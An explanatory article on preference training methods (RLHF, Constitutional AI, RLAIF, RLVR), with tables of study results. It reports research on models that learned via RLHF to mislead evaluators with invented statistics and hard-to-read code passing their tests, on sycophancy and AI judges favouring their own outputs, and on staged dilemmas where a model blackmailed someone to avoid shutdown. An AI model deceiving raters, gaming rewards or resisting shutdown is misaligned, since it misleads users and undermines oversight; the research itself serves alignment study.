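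These corrections can go too far. If longer mark-ups are better on average, the length term attributes some of the value of their content to length, and the policy may learn to leave out useful explanations. Instructions to raters can also overcorrect, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

Lambert thinks length and formatting biases are easier to detect and fix than sycophancy. A line of code can count words, but no such simple check can spot sycophancy, because that requires knowing whether the user is right. Other biases may be even harder to see in a finished dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that sustained strain during rating work can change what people reward, regardless of whether the responses agree with the user's beliefs.

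### Answers that raters cannot check

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science or engineering students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it and write their own tests.

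The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming reward imitated a hurried reviewer. A program earned it by passing its problem's two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that people wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points and their judgements became less accurate.

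| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the story model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so they had not become careless.

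Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup caused much of this. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to about 480, which left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story. Because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, the policy could earn more reward only by sounding more plausible.

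Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the original code had also shortened about a third of the prompts.

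The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long document. That fairly describes some rating work, but their paper did not mention it, and a competent developer would at least let the policy read the whole story. The experiment therefore seems good evidence of what happens when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

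The incentive itself is easy to derive. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The overall approval rate is

$$P = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a fraction $c$ of a policy's answers are correct, and raters accept a fraction $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones. A small increase in $c$ raises approval by $t - f$ times as much, while a small increase in $f$ raises it by $1 - c$ times as much. If raters accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, increasing the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points raises approval by 5 points. If they accept 70% of wrong answers, the same improvement raises approval by only 1 point, and the policy gains more from making its wrong answers persuasive.

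The problem can therefore grow as models become more capable than their raters. On harder tasks, raters miss more errors, so $f$ moves closer to $t$. Training also removes the errors that raters notice, which leaves the ones they don't. But a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and if it is right 99% of the time, it has little to gain from persuasion. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the rater to check and that the model still often gets wrong.

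### Whose preferences count

Even careful, well-informed raters may disagree, and a reward model has to combine their choices into one score. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Raters are a much smaller group, and InstructGPT's were not representative of the public.

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that changing the raters can change what a model learns. The way a reward model combines raters' choices can also produce results that few of them would expect. Suppose 100 lawyers compare three mark-ups of the supply agreement. Mark-up A is aggressive, B is short and conciliatory, and C is a sloppier version of B. Fifty-five lawyers rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

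Suppose 100 lawyers compare each pair of three mark-ups, A, B and C. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, but B beats C 100 to 0. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The reward model then predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, so training favours B even though most of the lawyers preferred A. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. The lawyers' disagreement would not be visible in the scores or the finished policy.

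Developers can preserve disagreement among raters by recording who made each choice and training a separate reward model for each group, or by training a model to predict the range of opinions instead of a single score. They then have to decide openly how much weight each group gets, which is left implicit in a majority vote.

Another option is to adapt responses to each user, but this can bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the experiment shows how sensitive the models are to profiles rather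 than how often they become sycophantic in practice.

### Better raters, and help for them

Expert raters address the most obvious weakness, which is that non-experts can prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong. For example, a lawyer who knows the law on limitation of liability will reject a flawed contract mark-up that would fool a crowd worker. But experts are scarce, and they too run short of time and have blind spots.

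AI can help people check more than they could alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used, so the result suggests that a persuasive model is less likely to mislead people when another model has an incentive to expose its errors.

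A simpler approach is to show raters a written critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to point out errors in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. For factual claims, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports 75% agreement between an AI grader with web access and human checkers. Staff who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to correctly identify more of the factual errors than the human checkers did. Wen and colleagues caution that few studies have tested such assistance on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

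Some raters may already be using language models without the developer's knowledge. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. From keystrokes and an automatic text classifier, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The share among preference raters could be higher or lower, because their task is to choose between responses, and a chatbot's help with that would be much harder to detect than its help with writing. Nvidia banned the use of language models when collecting HelpSteer3, but a ban is difficult to enforce when raters work from home.

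Hidden chatbot use also undermines the usual safeguard of asking several people. A majority vote among three raters who are each right 84% of the time helps only if their errors are independent. If two of them paste the question into the same chatbot, which is also right 84% of the time, those two always agree and decide the vote. The majority is then right 84% of the time, no more often than a single rater.

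Lambert's textbook defends human data with the rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. Sycophancy and the preference for longer answers show that human bias is not negligible. But human biases vary between groups of raters, as the three datasets in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study show, so a developer can detect some of them by comparing groups and dilute them by mixing groups, whereas a single AI judge applies the same bias to every pair. Shapira and colleagues instead see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on AI oversight, which need not inherit raters' biases. That argument is stronger for explicit rules than for AI judges, since a judge trained on human preferences may also have learned to favour agreement.

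## AI models as raters in place of people

Replacing human raters with an AI model mainly changes the source of the standard for judging responses. People use their own sense of what makes a good response, whereas an AI model's ratings depend on its earlier training and the developer's instructions.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. Bai and colleagues then trained it in two stages to be harmless, guided by short written principles they call a constitution.

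In the first stage, the model produces demonstrations by revising its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk. The original request and the rewritten answer make one demonstration.

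The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well rewriting without them. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

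In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model receives the conversation, both responses and a principle, such as one that favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It then answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better. The researchers record the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, the label is 75% for A. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A was better.

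For a soft label $q$, the reward model's loss becomes

$$L = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A label of 75% therefore asks for a score gap of 1.10. A hard label sets no such target, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Soft labels worked much better in these experiments.

The team also tried having the rater reason before answering. After reasoning, the rater usually settled on one response, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped, and it also capped the target gap at 0.41.

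People still supplied much of the data:

| Data | Source |
|---|---|
| Principles | Researchers wrote 16 for the rewrites and 16 for the comparisons |
| Harmful prompts | People wrote 42,496, and a model wrote 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts for fine-tuning | People wrote 135,296 |
| Choices about helpfulness | People made 135,296 |
| Choices about harmlessness | A model made 182,831 |

At a given level of helpfulness, crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness choices. But the comparison favoured the new method. The human choices came from an earlier project in which workers tended to reward evasive answers, such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, Anthropic told workers to choose, between two equally harmless answers, the one that explained its objections. The experiment is good evidence that a short list of principles can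 replace a large set of human harmlessness labels, but it doesn't show that AI raters would do better than people given the same instructions.

Too much training against the AI-labelled reward model led to the familiar problem of overoptimization. Some models became preachy or added stock reassurance to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The same correction with human raters would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

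### Anthropic's constitution today

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for them. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings resemble the two kinds of data in the 2022 method. Anthropic does not give quantities, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's preference data still comes from people.

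*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, warns that a model might infer something unintended from a rigid rule. For example, a model that learned to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this didn't help the user, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. An AI rater that applied the rule literally would reinforce that conclusion.

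*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the rewriting method. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Claude wrote requests from users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own and drafted advice for them. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it.

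Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of the staged dilemmas. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of the advice lowered the rate to about 1%, but only to 19% when the final rewrite was left out. Using a model only to select responses was much less effective. When the researchers trained on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI judge had confirmed that the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas, the rate fell only to 15%. Filtering by the score of the reward model used in RLHF was even less effective, and the researchers think this is because its scores poorly reflect good behaviour in such situations.

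### A direct comparison with human raters

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show how well AI labels work alone. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this by changing only the source of the labels. They used public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of responses. They had PaLM 2 Large choose between the same responses, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

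The researchers gave the AI rater instructions, the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, then read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". In some versions, the rater first generated an explanation of which response was better, and the researchers added this to its input before reading off the probabilities. They repeated the process with the responses in the opposite order and averaged each response's probabilities. Suppose a rater comparing mark-ups of the supply agreement gives mark-up A a probability of 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The soft label for A is then 60%. If the rater always chose whichever mark-up came first, the label would be 50%, and the reward model would learn nothing about which was better.

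People then judged the trained models.

| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. For dialogues that tested harmlessness, people rated each response separately and judged 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. This advantage was statistically significant, but a refusal counts as harmless even when the user needed an answer, so the figures don't show which model handled the conversations better overall.

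Both RLAIF and RLHF made responses longer, but they still beat SFT after the researchers corrected for length. In a sample of summaries, the researchers noticed that RLHF sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, where RLAIF did not, but that RLAIF's summaries were sometimes less fluent. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality.

With its best prompt, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people's choices on 78% of the summary pairs. People agreed with each other 73–77% of the time in the original dataset, but the AI rater's pairs were probably easier, because the researchers had kept only those for which the human rater was highly confident. On dialogue, the best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Adding worked examples to the instructions usually lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness.

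Smaller raters agreed with people less often, at 74% for PaLM 2 Small and 63% for Extra-Small. Yet when Extra-Small labelled the summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. The figure with the Large rater was 71%, which was not significantly higher. Many of the small rater's mistakes may have cancelled out.

These results suggest that AI raters can replace people for short, familiar tasks. However, the results come from older models, and each short conversation or post contained everything the raters needed. Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts for work in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, which would include work on the supply agreement.

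### Scoring responses during training

In direct RLAIF, the AI rater scores each new response during reinforcement learning, and there is no separate reward model. The rater gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward comes from the average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If a judge gives a mark-up a 10% chance of deserving 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8, the average score is 7.3. Rescaling the scores linearly to run from −1 to 1 turns this into a reward of 0.4. With the probabilities included, two mark-ups that the judge would score as 7 can receive different rewards.

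Direct RLAIF avoids having a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the rater and found that people preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 74% of the time. People also preferred them to summaries from ordinary RLAIF with the same small rater 60% of the time.

For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the policy before training. People preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time, so a model can improve using its own judgements.

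Without a reward model, the judge has to score every response produced during training, so a large judge takes a lot of compute. In ordinary RLAIF, a large model labels the pairs once, and a small reward model then scores the responses. Skipping the reward model also doesn't correct the judge's faults. If the judge overrates long mark-ups, the policy can learn to exploit that directly.

### Feedback or a better teacher?

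AI feedback sometimes succeeds because the demonstrations that preceded it were weak. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues point out that many open models learned from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from feedback by the stronger GPT-4. (The lead author is not the Sharma of the sycophancy study.) These models therefore had no chance to learn from GPT-4 until the feedback stage, and demonstrations by GPT-4 might have worked just as well as its feedback.

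They tested this on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using several base models. One recipe was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Another was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO on GPT-4's choices between responses to the other 90%. A third was SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on GPT-4's feedback generally raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's demonstrations alone matched or beat this combination for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

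The researchers tried to set up the comparison in favour of feedback. They put one of the teacher's answers in each training pair, because this worked better than pairing two of the student's own. They also used GPT-4 both to choose between answers for training and to judge the final results. This may have helped the SFT recipe too, since GPT-4 may rate students higher if they have learned to write like it. It is therefore harder to tell how much of the result would hold with human judges.

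A simplified calculation in the paper, based on 100 possible responses ranked by quality, helps explain why imitation can work better than learning from preferences. A strong teacher mostly writes responses around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th. If the student imitates the teacher, it ends up near the 80th. If it learns from choices between pairs of its own responses, it improves but remains well below the teacher, because almost none of those responses are as good as the teacher's.

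The base model also mattered, and better response pairs did not make up for a weaker one. Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% after training on choices between its own responses, and only 47.6% after training on choices between Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with Llama's.

Access to a stronger teacher can't explain every gain from AI feedback. In the direct RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge was the policy's own starting checkpoint, so there was no stronger model to imitate, and human evaluators still saw an improvement. The most capable models also have no stronger model to imitate. When a small model has a strong teacher available, it makes sense to start with demonstrations and then check what feedback adds.

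Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to RLHF, because people who write demonstrations may not put in the effort that detailed answers need. They also think AI feedback could be more useful when the response pairs contain enough good answers.

### Position, self-preference and leakage

AI raters have biases that can distort training even when their overall agreement with people is high. Position bias is the easiest to detect, because a developer can swap the responses and see whether the choice changes. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured it with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, while Claude v1 did so 24% of the time and usually favoured the first answer. This was a hard test, since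 a judge had little reason to prefer either answer, but training data can contain many such pairs.

Judges may also prefer their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a general bias.

Later work made self-preference more plausible. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 could tell its own text from text by other models and people 73.5% of the time. When they fine-tuned models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own text also grew. A difference in quality between a judge's own answers and others' would not explain why the preference rises with recognition.

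A model acting as a judge can give inflated ratings to a student model trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on answers from different models, then had those models judge the students. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in both roles, the win rate each judge gave its own student was about 24% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average for that student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect was close to zero, so it depends a lot on the models involved.

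Averaging a judge's ratings over both orders of the answers reduces position bias, but there is no similar fix for a judge's bias towards answers from its own model family. A judge from another family is less likely to favour the student's style, and using a panel of judges can reduce the effect of each one's biases. Human checks remain important because judges from different companies may have learned some of the same preferences from similar data.

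### Sending difficult comparisons to people

If an AI rater's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of comparison, a developer can save people's time for those. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then calculate the score gap for each pair:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{AI's choice}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})$$

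A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero suggests the comparison is difficult or the label is wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the pairs with the next lowest gaps to people.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and whichever AI labels look reliable. Each human label appears several times so that the more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. This process repeats for several rounds on a sample of the data, and the final reward model labels the full dataset.

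The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, using human labels for 6% of the data, and on Reddit summaries, using human labels for 7%. Accuracy in predicting human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. The 89.6% is well above the accuracy of Anthropic's own reward model in predicting its workers' choices, so the conversation comparisons in this test were probably cleaner or easier.

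They also used DPO to train policies on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy to the SFT model.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

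The targeted approach did best on both datasets. Xu and colleagues think it beat fully human labelling because it left out some noisy or biased human labels. Its lead over human labels is only two or three points and was measured by only one AI judge, but its advantage over random selection on the conversations is more convincing. Using a weaker initial rater, GPT-4o mini, gave almost the same result on the summaries (62.4%).

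In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which comparisons to send to people by predicting how much a human label would help. They collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. The best mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than human labels or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

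These gains depend on choosing the right comparisons. Lee and colleagues had also combined human and AI feedback and found no improvement over human feedback alone.

### Low noise, high bias?

The evidence supports Lambert's rule of thumb about AI labels, at least on bias. If GPT-4o's mistakes were random, a reward model trained on many of its labels would average them out and predict human choices better than the labels did. When Xu and colleagues ran their method on HH-RLHF without any human labels, accuracy began at 75.0% and was only 75.7% after five rounds. With human corrections, it reached 87.7% in the same test, so the reward model could learn the right pattern, but without those corrections it had learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

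Lee and colleagues had the AI rater generate several explanations for each pair of responses and averaged the resulting preferences. This should reduce random error, but agreement with people fell, which suggests that random error was not the main cause of disagreement. Bai and colleagues did get a small improvement from averaging five explanations, so some of the error was random.

AI labels have little noise in the sense that a model can return the same probabilities every time it gets exactly the same input. But reversing the order of the responses often changes the verdict, and Bansal and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo that asking for ratings instead of rankings can change it too. Fixing the order and format makes the labels repeatable, but an arbitrary choice of either can then bias the labels consistently.

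A small calculation shows when a biased rater can still be useful. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one style of contract mark-up to another. A developer estimates that share from $n$ independent human choices, or from an AI judge whose estimate is always off by $b$. The expected squared errors are

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \quad\text{for people, and}\quad b^2 \quad\text{for the AI judge}$$

so they are equal at $n = p(1-p)/b^2$. If 60% of people prefer the first style and the judge is off by 10 percentage points, the two are equally accurate at 24 human choices. If it is off by only 5 points, the number is 96. With fewer human choices than that, the AI judge is more accurate on average. With more, people are, and adding further AI labels doesn't help.

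The calculation assumes that people have no shared bias, but they do when they judge flattery or answers they can't check. It still explains why AI raters can look excellent in small experiments but limit a large training run. It also suggests checking each kind of prompt separately, since a rater with a small average bias can be very inaccurate on contracts and accurate on almost everything else.

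## Unit tests and other checks run by a program

In some fields, developers can avoid an AI judge's biases by having an ordinary program check the response. Unit tests and answer keys give no credit for tidy code or a confident tone. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), still depends on people to decide what counts as success, and a response with errors that their checks miss can still be rewarded.

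The simplest check uses an answer key. A program extracts the final answer from a response to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and compares it with the correct answer. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking code takes more preparation because the program has to run it.

### Building a coding task

Many coding tasks follow the design of SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue with a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. The function should find every $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$, but it missed $x = 0$ when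 $a$ was a multiple of $p$, as with $n = 5$, $a = 289$ and $p = 17$.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) lists what a task needs besides the issue. For the SymPy example, the parts are:

| Part | What it contains | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The report of the missing root | A user or developer of SymPy |
| Repository | All of SymPy's code just before the fix | SymPy's developers |
| Reference patch | The fix that the developers adopted | SymPy's developers |
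| Tests that must start to pass | Checks that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code | SymPy's developers, along with the fix |
| Tests that must keep passing | Checks that the rest of the library still works | SymPy's developers |
| Environment | The right versions of Python and other software, with a script that runs the tests | The benchmark's makers |

The model receives the issue and the repository but not the tests. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a patch. The script then runs both sets of tests, and the attempt passes only if every test passes.

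People wrote most of this material for their own purposes, long before anyone used it for training. Environments in which the old code still runs are scarce. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents 2,438 training tasks with working environments and 64,689 issues without them. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes AI agents that build the environments automatically. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents turned 225 of 671 issues into valid tasks, at about two cents each. The researchers advise against using issues whose tests crash on the old code, for instance because they call a function that doesn't exist yet. Such a test can fail a good patch just because the patch gives the function a different name.

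Developers can also make new tasks from working code, and *SWE-Nexus* (2026) describes several ways to do this. SWE-smith changes the code so that tests which used to pass now fail, and the task is to fix it. R2E-Gym starts from a past change to a project and generates both the tests and the problem description.

### Learning from a group of attempts

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without this network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

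$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage takes the place of $r - b$ in the basic update.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the SymPy task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

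| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on the training update. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Some variants of GRPO discard these groups.

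This makes training on hard tasks inefficient. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of a pass in eight attempts, so most groups of eight contribute nothing to training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to train a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, where the only reward came from passing the tests after a long series of commands. The researchers also blame the difficulty of setting up the tasks.

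GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a patch fails because of one wrong line, training discourages the good lines too, and the wrong line stands out only over many attempts. The standard version also divides each response's loss by its length, so it penalizes each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. Lambert says this kind of bias can lead a model to overthink.

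### From Tülu 3 to coding agents

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an early form of RLVR that kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the response. It used PPO to train the model on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the response complies. This final stage used only about 10,000 prompts, after roughly a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs. It improved the targeted skills, such as school mathematics, without a marked drop in the model's other scores.

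DeepSeek-R1, the best-known RLVR model, made this kind of training its main stage but also used demonstrations and preference data. In Lambert's account, DeepSeek began with more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning demonstrations sampled from an earlier model, R1-Zero. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the model stopped improving. Next, it ran supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, about a quarter of which were responses to general queries. A last round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models trained on preferences.

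Many developers now combine specialist teachers through on-policy distillation, and these teachers also go through extensive reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 has nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten. Practice still varies. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows how a company can add to such a model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started from Kimi K3 and used the reward

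$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the price of spending more at each level of reasoning effort. With an invented $\lambda_e$ of 0.05 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.9 and one that costs $6 earns 0.7. A group in which every attempt succeeds can then still teach the model something, because the cheaper attempts score above average.

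Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, but Cognition's training added another 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The company tripled the number of training environments for SWE-2 and used earlier versions of the model to keep strengthening the verifiers.

### How few problems are enough?

Some evidence supports Foody's claim that automatic feedback is data-efficient. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average over six benchmarks was 35.7% after training on the single problem and 35.9% after training on all 1,209.

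Almost every problem the researchers tried raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points, except ones on which the model could hardly earn a reward. One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to the last step, which was to compute the cube root of 2048. The answer key gave a slightly wrong value, 12.8. The model produced that value in 6.3% of its attempts and the more accurate 12.7 in 57.8%.

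The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from this problem. Wang and colleagues see their results as support for the view that the base model could already reason well, and they attribute much of the gain to better formatting, both with one problem and with the full set. They also raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points without any check, by training the model only to vary its output more.

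Other experiments from 2025 used rewards unrelated to the answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, some of which got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

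Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is that the algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. A third view is that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the results, and that strong models benefit more from random rewards, whatever their family.

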